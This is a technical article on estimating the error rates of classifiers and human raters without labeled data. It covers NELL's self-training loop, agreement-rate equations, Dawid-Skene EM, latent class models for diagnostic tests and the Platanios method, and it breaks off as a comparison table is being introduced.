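# Estimating the Accuracy of Self-Training Learners Without Labeled Data

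## Why a self-training system needs to estimate its own accuracy

Self-training methods train a machine-learning model on labels that the model, or a system it belongs to, has produced. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, for instance by deciding whether a phrase names a city. People first supply a small set of correct labels. The classifier then labels a much larger collection of inputs, and its more confident outputs, called pseudo-labels, are added to the training data. This is inexpensive because unlabeled text and images cost very little. But some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the next round of training treats them as correct. The classifier can gradually become less accurate as a result, a problem called drift.

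Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on examples whose true labels they know and counting the mistakes. Self-training is attractive mainly where such examples are scarce, so this check is least reliable where drift is most likely. Since the 1970s, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on a substitute that doesn't need labels. They take several classifiers (or several people) doing the same job, record how often they agree on unlabeled inputs, and infer how often each one is wrong. This inference depends on assumptions about how the classifiers' mistakes relate to one another, and most of the difficulty comes from these assumptions.

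### NELL and its training loop

Much of this work developed around the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University that began reading the web in January 2010. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, designed it to extract more facts from web pages each day and to learn to extract them better than the day before. The first version began with 123 categories, such as cities, birds and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. The developers supplied only 10 to 15 examples for each category and relation.

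NELL has several classifiers for each category, and each uses a different view, or kind of evidence about the same phrase. One uses spelling, since a phrase that ends in "burgh" may well be a city. Another uses the surrounding words, so a phrase that often follows "mayor of" counts as a likely city. A third looks for lists and tables on web pages where the phrase appears alongside known cities.

The system's classifiers all propose candidate facts to a shared knowledge base. In the 2010 version, a component called the Knowledge Integrator promoted a candidate to a belief if one source gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several sources proposed it with less confidence. Every classifier then retrained on the larger set of beliefs, and the cycle repeated. Carlson and colleagues compare the loop to expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and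 re-estimating a model's parameters from those guesses.

NELL learns from its false beliefs in the same way as from its true ones. Suppose it promotes a phrase that is not a city to the city category. The spelling classifier then has an incorrect positive example. The context classifier looks for wordings that occur around the phrase and may adopt some of them as signs of a city. The list-reader uses the phrase as a seed in web searches and collects whatever appears next to it. The error can also affect other categories. NELL does not promote a phrase to a category that excludes one it already belongs to, so a false belief can block the correct one. The first version of NELL never demoted a promoted belief, although later versions could delete beliefs.

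Carlson and colleagues noticed early on that NELL "makes mistakes that lead to learning to make additional mistakes". In one case, NELL had correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good, and its context classifier learned the pattern "X are enabled in" from that word. The pattern then led it to classify "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The spelling classifier made the same mistake because the phrase ended in "cookies", so the two classifiers agreed on a wrong answer.

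### Why labeled tests run out

With only a dozen or so labeled examples per category, holding back even a few to test each classifier periodically takes away a good part of the training data. The knowledge base cannot be used to check the classifiers either, because its contents came from them.

People can label more phrases, as NELL's developers did, but the number of labels needed grows quickly. For the 2010 evaluation, human judges checked up to 25 beliefs from each of three periods for each of 14 of NELL's 178 predicates (its categories and relations), or about a thousand beliefs in all. Their judgments measured the accuracy of the beliefs the whole system had promoted, not the error rate of each classifier. NELL later grew to 754 predicates (293 categories and 461 relations), with more than 4,100 separate functions to learn. Measuring an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point,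 at 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,800 randomly drawn labeled phrases. Even if all classifiers for the same predicate shared a test set, 754 predicates would need about 1.4 million labels.

Developers can reuse a test set after a classifier retrains, because the true labels of most phrases do not change. But the test set becomes less and less representative of the phrases the system is currently deciding on. NELL, for example, tends to find the commonly mentioned members of a category first and then moves on to obscure ones, for which it has less evidence. New unlabeled phrases, however, are always available, and every classifier can give an output on each of them.

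### What agreement measures

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, set out the basic relation between agreement and error, with NELL as one of their two test cases. Take two binary classifiers, f₁ and f₂, which answer yes or no for an input X with true label Y. Three quantities matter:

- The error rate of the first classifier, e₁ = P(f₁(X) ≠ Y), is the probability that its output differs from the true label. The second has error rate e₂ in the same way.
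- The joint error rate, e₁₂ = P(f₁(X) ≠ Y and f₂(X) ≠ Y), is the probability that both are wrong on the same input.
- The agreement rate, a₁₂ = P(f₁(X) = f₂(X)), is the probability that they give the same output.

Only the agreement rate is measurable without labels. One runs both classifiers on a sample of unlabeled inputs and counts the matches.

Two binary classifiers agree in exactly two situations, when both are right and when both are wrong. (With three or more labels this fails, since two classifiers can be wrong in different ways.) The probability that both are wrong is e₁₂. The probability that both are right is one minus the probability that at least one is wrong. Adding e₁ and e₂ counts the inputs where both are wrong twice, so the probability that at least one is wrong is e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂. Hence

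a₁₂ = e₁₂ + [1 − (e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂)] = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

As a check, suppose the two classifiers label 1,000 phrases. The first is wrong on 100 and the second on 200, and both are wrong on 50 of the same phrases. So only the first is wrong on 50 phrases, and only the second is wrong on 150. They disagree on those 200 phrases and agree on the other 800. The formula gives the same agreement rate, 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

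The derivation requires no assumptions about how the classifiers work or how their mistakes relate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models, describes these agreement equations as a precursor of its own method and notes that they follow from logic alone. However, there is one equation and three unknowns. All the rows below produce the same 80% agreement.

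| e₁ | e₂ | e₁₂ | Both right | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Adding classifiers does not by itself provide enough equations to solve for the error rates. For N classifiers, Platanios and colleagues count 2^N − 1 error rates, one for each non-empty subset, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement equations, one for each subset of two or more. There are always at least N too few equations, and the real shortfall is larger because some equations are redundant. For three binary classifiers, for example, the three pairwise agreement rates already determine the rate at which all three agree.

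Still, a single agreement rate sets a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates. Rearranging the equation gives the disagreement rate as (e₁ − e₁₂) + (e₂ − e₁₂), the share of inputs where exactly one classifier is wrong. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong 10% of the time or more. High agreement doesn't set an upper limit, because two classifiers that always agree could share any error rate.

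*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) shows the same asymmetry with a different method. For each possible number of test items whose correct answer is "yes", the alarm checks whether all the classifiers could be more than 50% correct on each label, given how many times each one answered yes. If this is impossible for every number, at least one classifier must be failing. The alarm does not go off if all the classifiers fail in the same way.

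### The mirror image

The last row of the table is the second row with each classifier's error rate e replaced by 1 − e, and with the inputs on which both classifiers were right now counted as inputs on which both are wrong. The agreement rate stays the same because reversing every true label would not change the classifiers' outputs, which are all that anyone observes. No amount of unlabeled data can therefore be used to distinguish good classifiers from equally consistent bad ones.

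Platanios and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring every error rate to be below 0.5, so that each classifier does better than chance. This leaves a single solution when the mirror image is the only other one. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, records which label each of three classifiers gave, which keeps more of the data than agreement rates do. The paper shows that two solutions remain even when the classifiers' errors are independent within each label. Choosing between them requires something outside the data, such as confidence in the classifiers or knowledge of how common a label is. In income records, for example, high earners are known to be a minority.

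The better-than-chance assumption is easy to meet for a rare category. If 2% of phrases name rivers, a classifier that always answers no has an error rate of only 2%, so it meets the assumption without ever finding a river. The assumption is therefore usually safe for NELL's categories, but meeting it is weak evidence that a classifier works well.

### Two kinds of independence

The problem is the unknown joint error rate. The standard way to eliminate it is to assume that the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which can mean either of two different assumptions.

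Two classifiers make independent errors if knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the agreement equation becomes a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂. This single equation has two unknowns, so it can't determine both error rates. For example, 80% agreement is consistent with error rates of 0 and 0.2, but also with both error rates being about 0.113. Adding a third classifier gives three pairwise equations with three unknowns, which can be solved exactly if all three classifiers beat chance.

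Conditional independence given the label is a statement about each label separately. Among inputs that truly are cities, one classifier's output says nothing about the other's, and the same holds among inputs that are not. For every pair of outputs a and b and each true label y,

P(f₁ = a, f₂ = b | Y = y) = P(f₁ = a | Y = y) · P(f₂ = b | Y = y).

Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose 10% of phrases are cities, and that each of two classifiers misses half the cities and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else. Each has an error rate of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. If they are conditionally independent, the joint error rate is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.025. Error independence would give 0.059 squared, about 0.0035, which is seven times too small. Learning that one classifier erred makes it likely that the phrase was a city, and cities are where the other classifier errs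 too. In general, if p is the share of true cities, m₁ and m₂ are the rates at which the classifiers miss cities, and w₁ and w₂ the rates at which they wrongly accept other phrases, conditional independence gives

e₁₂ − e₁e₂ = p(1 − p)(m₁ − w₁)(m₂ − w₂).

The two assumptions give the same joint error rate only in certain cases, such as when one classifier has the same error rate on both labels.

The literature is imprecise about the difference between independent errors and independence given the correct label. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) states conditional independence in symbols but describes it in words as one classifier's errors being independent of another's. Platanios and colleagues assume independent errors when they use the product e₁e₂ in their exact solution, but they describe the features behind NELL's classifiers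 as somewhat independent given the correct label, which supports the other assumption. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts their general agreement equations but rejects the exact solution because it relies on an impossible factorization. "Impossible" seems too strong, since the factorization holds in the special cases just described. But the objection is right for classifiers that are independent only within each label, and rare categories make the discrepancy large.

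It also means that a high joint error rate has more than one possible cause. In the 2026 study *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 32 language models judged items from three language-inference tasks, and all 32 disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively. Multiplying their separate error rates predicts far fewer than one such item per task. According to the study, some items may be harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if the models had no shared flaw.

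### Consistency and correctness

NELL relies on its components making independent errors even before anyone estimates its accuracy. Carlson and colleagues designed its components to make uncorrelated errors, reasoning that if two components are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, they will make the same mistake at most 1% of the time. This reasoning justifies promoting a candidate belief when several sources propose it, and more than half of the beliefs in the 2010 run had multiple sources. NELL's developers also trained the classifiers to agree with one another. If the errors are shared, the promotion rule admits false beliefs, and an accuracy estimate that assumes independence will also be too high.

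A system like this can check whether its parts are consistent with each other, but it has no independent way to check whether they are correct. NELL's developers therefore asked under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct, a general question that they regarded as open.

The 1,000 phrases from earlier show that classifiers can agree more without becoming more accurate. The two classifiers begin with error rates of 10% and 20% and agree on 800 phrases. If retraining corrects each one on the phrases where only it was wrong, both end with an error rate of 5%. If each keeps its own mistakes and picks up the other's, both end up wrong on 250 phrases, an error rate of 25%. In both cases, the agreement rate rises from 80% to 100%. A third classifier could help distinguish the two outcomes if its errors were independent of the first two classifiers' errors,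 but in NELL the third classifier retrains from the same knowledge base.

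## Estimating observers' errors without the truth: anaesthetists and diagnostic tests

Medical researchers had to estimate error rates without true labels long before NELL. They often can't be certain whether a patient has a disease, because an error-free test, called a gold standard, is too expensive or puts the patient at risk. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Unlike with NELL's classifiers, one doctor's mistakes don't become another doctor's training data. This makes it easier to defend the assumption that errors are independent, although that assumption turned out to be the weak point in medicine too.

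### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, analyzed ratings of how fit 45 patients were for surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and gave a rating from 1 to 4. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings but no known correct one.

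Dawid and Skene assumed that each patient belongs to a true class that nobody observes. Their model has two sets of unknowns:

- pₖ is the share of patients whose true class is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that observer j gives rating l to a patient whose true class is k.

For one observer, the second set forms a table called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each rating. Unlike an error rate, the matrix can show that an anaesthetist is reliable about the fittest patients but tends to rate the others one step too high. On a four-point scale it has 16 entries, of which 12 are free because each row adds up to one. Five anaesthetists therefore have 60 unknown probabilities between them, and the class shares add three more.

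The model assumes conditional independence given the label. If yᵢⱼ is observer j's rating of patient i, the probability of all the ratings that patient i received is

Σₖ pₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

The probabilities of the ratings multiply inside the sum because the ratings are independent once the class is fixed. The sum covers every class the patient might belong to. Multiplying this expression over all patients gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole table of ratings. The best estimates of p and θ are the values that maximize the likelihood.

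With the true classes in hand, estimating the matrices would only take counting. With the matrices in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for each patient. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used EM, which starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. The E-step computes Tᵢₖ, the probability that patient i belongs to class k:

Tᵢₖ = pₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ pₘ Πⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ).

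The M-step then counts, with each patient divided among the classes in these proportions. For I patients,

pₖ = (1/I) Σᵢ Tᵢₖ,

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of Tᵢₖ over patients whom j rated l) / (sum of Tᵢₖ over all patients).

A patient with a 70% chance of being in class 1 counts as 0.7 of a patient in that class. If an observer rated the same patient more than once, each rating enters the product and the counts separately.

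### One round of EM by hand

Suppose three anaesthetists, A, B and C, judge 30 patients as fit (−) or unfit (+) for surgery. The first five columns of the table contain invented data and the majority's verdict, and the last column contains the result of one E-step.

| A | B | C | Patients | Majority | Probability of being unfit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | + | 5 | unfit | 0.999 |
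| + | + | − | 3 | unfit | 0.982 |
| + | − | + | 1 | unfit | 0.869 |
| − | + | + | 1 | unfit | 0.869 |
| + | − | − | 1 | fit | 0.240 |
| − | + | − | 1 | fit | 0.240 |
| − | − | + | 2 | fit | 0.037 |
| − | − | − | 16 | fit | 0.002 |

The usual starting guess is that the majority is right, which makes 10 patients unfit and 20 fit. By that standard, A and B each miss one of the 10 unfit patients and wrongly flag one of the 20 fit ones, so their error rates are 0.10 and 0.05. C misses three unfit patients and wrongly flags two fit ones, for rates of 0.30 and 0.10.

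Suppose only A called a patient unfit. The probability that the patient is unfit and receives these three answers is 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.009, where 1/3 is the overall chance of being unfit. The probability that the patient is fit and receives the same answers is 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0285. Given the answers, the probability that the patient is unfit is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0285) = 0.24. If only C had called the patient unfit, it would be 0.037. Unlike a majority vote, which treats the two cases alike, EM gives more weight to the observer who has been more reliable so far.

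Summing the last column, weighted by the number of patients in each row, gives 10.26 unfit patients, a share of 0.342. The estimated share of unfit patients that A misses rises from 0.10 to 0.118, and C's rises from 0.30 to 0.337. Further rounds continue in the same direction, ending at 0.16 for both A and B and 0.37 for C, with 0.377 of patients unfit. All three looked better at finding unfit patients when judged against the majority vote, partly because each observer's own vote helps decide the majority.

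### Starting values and local maxima

No round of EM can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure way" to the best estimates, but it can stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit even though a very different set of values would. The result can therefore depend on the starting guess.

EM cannot improve on a starting guess that gives every patient the same class probabilities. The M-step then gives each observer a confusion matrix with identical rows, so the ratings carry no information about the class and the next E-step returns the same probabilities. Other guesses lead to the right answer with the class labels swapped. Four classes can be labeled in 24 ways, all with equal likelihood. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the labeling in which most observers do better than chance. Analysts can also run EM from several starting points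 and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which guards against poor local maxima. This does not help when most observers share an error, because the values with the highest likelihood may then be wrong.

### What the model found

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) refitted the model to the anaesthetists' ratings with a Bayesian method. It estimates that about 38% of the patients belonged to class 1, 41% to class 2, 14% to class 3 and 8% to class 4. All five anaesthetists appear fairly accurate, and their most common mistakes are typically off by one point on the scale. The one who rated each form three times gave the correct rating to about 86% of class 1 patients, with a 90% interval from 79% to 93%.

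For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gives one class a probability close to 1. The third patient on the list is an exception, with three ratings of 1 and four of 2, and the model gives class 2 a probability of 60%. But the high probabilities for the 40 depend on multiplying the probabilities of seven ratings as if each rating were separate evidence. Three of the seven came from one person, who may well have misread a form the same way each time. All seven were based on the same form, so an error on it could have misled everyone.

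The data are also sparse. With 8% of 45 patients in class 4, each anaesthetist's matrix row for that class depends on three or four people. Walter and Irwig expect the estimates to be very unstable except in much larger samples, and they note that Dawid and Skene tested stability by leaving out observers or patients. With so few patients, EM also tends to produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the original paper. If an observer's estimated chance of giving a class 4 patient a rating of 2 is zero, a single 2 from that observer rules out class 4, whatever the other ratings are. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting each row of each matrix with the equivalent of roughly eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

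### Two tests, two populations

Diagnostic tests usually give a yes-or-no result, and researchers often have only two of them to compare. Each test has two error rates, the share of true cases it misses (m) and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags (w). Medical papers usually report the complements, sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − w). If p is the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, then under conditional independence

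P(both positive) = p(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + (1 − p)w₁w₂,

P(only the first positive) = p(1 − m₁)m₂ + (1 − p)w₁(1 − w₂),

and the two remaining outcomes have similar formulas. The four probabilities add up to one, so the data supply only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Many different error rates fit them perfectly. A common way out was to declare one of the tests error-free. If it isn't, the other test takes the blame for its mistakes, and its error rates come out too high.

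In 1980 Hui and Walter proposed giving both tests to a second population with a different prevalence. Their example used two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the tine. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence. Walter and Irwig counted the frequencies and unknowns for this and other designs.

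| Design | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

The second population helps because the results in each population are a mixture of two fixed patterns, one for people with the disease and one for people without it, and only the proportions differ. Comparing the two mixtures makes it possible to work out the patterns, up to the mirror image. If the prevalence is the same in both populations, the second has the same mixture as the first, and the formulas for the error rates divide by zero. A small difference in prevalence is nearly as bad, because random variation in the counts then has a large effect on the estimates.

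The assumption of constant accuracy can fail for ordinary medical reasons. Mammograms may be harder to read at some ages because breast tissue changes. In a 1977 study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, Goddard argued that infections are heavier where the disease is common, so a test misses fewer of them there. If error rates can differ between the two populations, the design has 10 unknowns for its six frequencies, and the second population no longer helps to estimate them.

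### Three radiologists

A third observer makes a second population unnecessary. Walter and Irwig illustrate this with chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers each recorded whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. The table compares the maximum likelihood estimates with rates measured against the majority opinion.

| Reader | Wrongly reported thickening | Missed thickening | Missed, judged by the majority |
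| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 15.8% |

As in the invented example, the readers look better at finding cases when they are judged against the majority opinion. But the maximum likelihood figures are imprecise. The estimated prevalence is 5.4%, or about 91 men, and the standard errors of the miss rates range from 11 to 17 percentage points.

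Reader 2 looks the least accurate because readers 1 and 3 both reported thickening in 53 men, compared with 46 for readers 1 and 2 and 45 for readers 2 and 3. Under the model, this extra agreement counts as evidence that readers 1 and 3 are more accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that readers 1 and 3 might instead have made some of the same mistakes.

The formulas for three tests show exactly how this happens. Let c₁₂ be the share of people whom tests 1 and 2 both flag, minus the share expected if their results were unrelated. Let d = 1 − m − w, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Conditional independence implies c₁₂ = p(1 − p)d₁d₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

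d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / [c₂₃ p(1 − p)].

Finding p also requires the share of people whom all three tests flag. If tests 1 and 3 share errors, c₁₃ rises. It is in the numerator for tests 1 and 3 but in the denominator for test 2, so tests 1 and 3 usually look better and test 2 looks worse. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-test estimates in closed form and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

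An extreme case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose three observers are each wrong on 20% of patients, whether sick or healthy, but the first two always give the same answer. The model fits the data perfectly if it treats the first two as infallible. The third observer's errors are independent of theirs, so they disagree on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of patients. The estimated error rates are then 0%, 0% and 32%. If two of NELL's classifiers had learned the same mistakes from the knowledge base, they could distort the estimates in the same direction.

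### Different accuracies behind the same data

With four or more tests, the frequencies outnumber the unknowns, so analysts can check whether the independence model fits. Walter and Irwig caution that the check may have little power, and that a poor fit can have causes other than dependence, such as observers improving over time. Even when the model clearly fails, the check does not provide the correct error rates.

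For example, several tests may misclassify the same borderline people. Suppose 20% of people are obviously ill, and each test flags them 95% of the time. Another 60% are obviously healthy, and each test flags them 5% of the time. The remaining 20% are borderline, and each test flags them 30% of the time. Within each group, the tests err independently. The borderline people might have mild cases of the disease, or they might be healthy but resemble patients.

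| Borderline patients are | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sick | 40% | 62.5% | 95% | 18% |
| healthy | 20% | 95% | 88.75% | 10% |

Both versions predict the same frequency for every combination of test results, however many tests there are. More unlabeled patients would not help either.

Medical statisticians had developed models that allow for dependent tests. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that these models' estimates of diagnostic error are sensitive to the kind of dependence assumed. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of their work, it is "generally nearly impossible" to tell the competing models apart. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the accuracies that a model implies.

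The 2026 simulation study *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes two common types of such models. Some add a term for each dependence between tests, while others give each patient a hidden trait, such as severity, that affects several tests. The 2024 paper *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends choosing the dependence structure in advance where possible, using knowledge of how the tests work. For example, two tests that measure the same substance in the blood are likely to fail together. This advice is harder to follow for classifiers that learn their own patterns and change them with each retraining.

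Getting true labels for some of the patients is a more dependable remedy. In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of patients make the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In the borderline example, a random sample of 50 people would include about 10 borderline cases, and finding out whether those 10 had the disease would be enough to choose between the two rows of the table.

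*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to machine-learning classifiers. The method runs EM on 1,000 unlabeled examples and 20, 50 or 100 labeled ones, whose labels stay fixed at their true values during the E-step. It models the classifiers' numerical scores jointly within each class, so it does not need to assume conditional independence. Across tasks that included hospital records and online comments, it reduced the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labeled examples alone. It also did better than the Dawid-Skene model.

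Twenty labels for each of NELL's 754 predicates would total about 15,000, far fewer than the 1.4 million needed for direct measurement, though the estimates might be less precise. The labeled and unlabeled examples must come from the same distribution, so a system that moves on to more obscure phrases would need new labels from time to time.

### Hui and Walter's method on a data stream

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapt the two-population design to classifiers. They train two classifiers on different columns of the same data, hoping the classifiers' errors will be independent. If the data have no natural division into populations, they use a clustering method to split them into two groups.

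Their first experiments used fixed datasets. On 369 breast tumor samples, the 95% intervals for all four error rates contained the true values, although both prevalence estimates were off. They also used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the two populations. None of those four intervals contained the true error rate, and every estimate was too low. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, missed 48% of high earners, but the estimate was 21%. It wrongly classified 9.4% of the others as high earners, but the estimate was 1.0%. Given the prevalences, these figures imply an estimated overall error rate of about 6% and a true rate of about 19%. Shared errors would bias the estimates downward, and differences in accuracy between women and men could also have contributed.

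The streaming version counts how often each of the four combinations of outputs occurs in each group. When a new example arrives, both classifiers label it, the clustering runs again on everything received so far, and the program updates the counts. Once there are enough examples, the program also computes new error rates from Hui and Walter's formulas after each arrival. This needs very little computation apart from the clustering, but the formulas sometimes have no real solution or give rates below zero or above one.

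On the tumor data, Slote and Lee left out the first 250 steps because the estimates were unstable. Examples also moved between groups as the clustering changed. Over the last 200 steps, the estimated rates of wrongly flagged samples were off by 0.10 and 0.15 on average, when the true rates were 0.18 and 0.23. One estimated prevalence was off by 0.35. The method also ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order. The estimated balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.96 for the random forest and 0.73 for the support vector machine, but the true values were 0.86 and 0.90. The streaming estimates have no confidence intervals, so a user would not have known how far to trust them.

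The experiment did not test whether the method can detect a decline, since the two classifiers do not retrain during the stream. A decline would also show up slowly, because the counts include every example from the beginning. If a classifier became worse after 10,000 examples, the next 1,000 would make up only about 9% of the data. Counting only recent examples would reveal a decline sooner but make the estimates noisier. A developer also couldn't use last month's and this month's data as the two populations, because the formulas assume that each classifier's error rates are the same in both.

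## Error rates from agreement rates: the 2014 test on NELL's classifiers

In 2014, Platanios and colleagues tried label-free estimation on classifiers from NELL. Their method uses only agreement rates, ignoring which label each classifier gave, and doesn't need a second population. They first solved the agreement equations exactly by assuming independent errors, then looked for a way to drop that assumption.

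### Earlier uses of disagreement

In 2001, *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, used disagreement between two classifiers with different views of the data to prove an upper limit on their error rates. Suppose the first classifier disagrees on 10% of the phrases that the second calls cities, and the two mostly agree about everything else. With enough unlabeled data, the first classifier then misses at most 0.1 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 12.5% of the true cities. A few labeled examples are still needed to rule out that both classifiers have the labels reversed. The 2014 paper describes this work as assuming independent errors, but the proof assumes that the views are conditionally independent given the label.

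In *Co-Validation* (2004), Madani, Pennock and Flake trained the same algorithm on two separate halves of the labeled data and measured how often the two classifiers disagreed. An average disagreement rate of d implies an average error rate of at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is 11.3% when d is 20%. The corresponding upper limit is 88.7%, too high to be of much use. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because an algorithm that always gives the same answer has a disagreement rate of zero however often it is wrong.

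Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, estimated error rates for cases where the frequency of each label is already known. Their approach can work even for a single classifier. If 10% of phrases name rivers, and a classifier with error rate e on both labels marks 18% of phrases as rivers, then 0.1(1 − e) + 0.9e = 0.18, which gives e = 10%. Donmez and colleagues warn that this simple formula can mislead when the two labels have different error rates. For example, a classifier that misses half the rivers and wrongly accepts 1% of other phrases marks only 5.9% of phrases as rivers, and the formula gives an error rate of −5%. The formula also requires the frequency of each label, which nobody knew for most of NELL's categories.

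### Three classifiers with independent errors

When two classifiers make independent errors, their agreement rate is a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂. Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives an equation that factors:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The quantity 1 − 2e is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. A third classifier adds two more equations of the same form. Multiplying the two that contain e₁ and dividing by the one that does not leaves only the first classifier's error rate:

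(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Taking the positive square root, because each classifier does better than chance, gives

e₁ = ½ [1 − √((2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1))].

As a check, suppose the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first two classifiers agree with probability 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.74. The first and third agree with probability 0.66, and the second and third with probability 0.62.

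| Pair | Agreement rate a | 2a − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

For the first classifier, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so e₁ = (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The same steps give 0.36 for the second classifier and 0.16 for the third, so e₂ = 0.2 and e₃ = 0.3.

This formula has the same structure as the one for three diagnostic tests, and shared errors distort both in the same way. It is also unstable for weak classifiers. If classifiers 2 and 3 are each wrong 45% of the time, 2a₂₃ − 1 is only 0.01, and mismeasuring their agreement rate by half a percentage point could double that value or reduce it to zero.

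The formula can give impossible error rates. Suppose three classifiers label 1,000 phrases. Classifier 2 is outvoted on 100 of them, classifier 3 on another 100, and classifier 1 on none. The agreement rates are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the estimated error rate of classifier 1 is −1.6%. Its true error rate could easily be 5%, if all three classifiers are wrong together on 50 other phrases. A negative estimate shows that the errors aren't independent, but not what the correct rate is.

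### Choosing the least dependent solution

Without independence, every group of two or more classifiers has its own joint error rate. The general counts, 2^N − 1 unknowns and 2^N − N − 1 equations, come to 15 and 11 for four classifiers and to 255 and 247 for eight. These gaps look small, but many of the equations are redundant, such as the one for the rate at which three classifiers all agree:

a₁₂₃ = 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + (e₁₂ + e₁₃ + e₂₃).

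The rate at which all three are wrong, e₁₂₃, cancels out.

Another way to count the unknowns is by how the classifiers can split. Four binary classifiers can divide into two sides in eight ways, counting unanimity as one. Unlabeled data show how often each split occurs but not how often each side is right, so eight quantities remain unknown however many phrases the classifiers label.

Platanios and colleagues choose among the possible solutions by looking for the one closest to independence. Their program finds the error rates that reproduce all the observed agreement rates and minimize

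c(e) = Σ_A (e_A − Π_{i∈A} eᵢ)²,

where A stands for each group of two or more classifiers and e_A for the probability that all of them are wrong. Each term compares a joint error rate with the product that independence would give. The solution must also satisfy two constraints. A group can't be wrong together more often than any smaller group within it, so e₁₂₃ can't exceed e₁₂. And every individual error rate must be below 0.5, which excludes the mirror image.

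Suppose three classifiers are equally accurate and each pair agrees on 80% of inputs. The table compares three of the possible solutions. The last column sums the squared differences for the three pairs.

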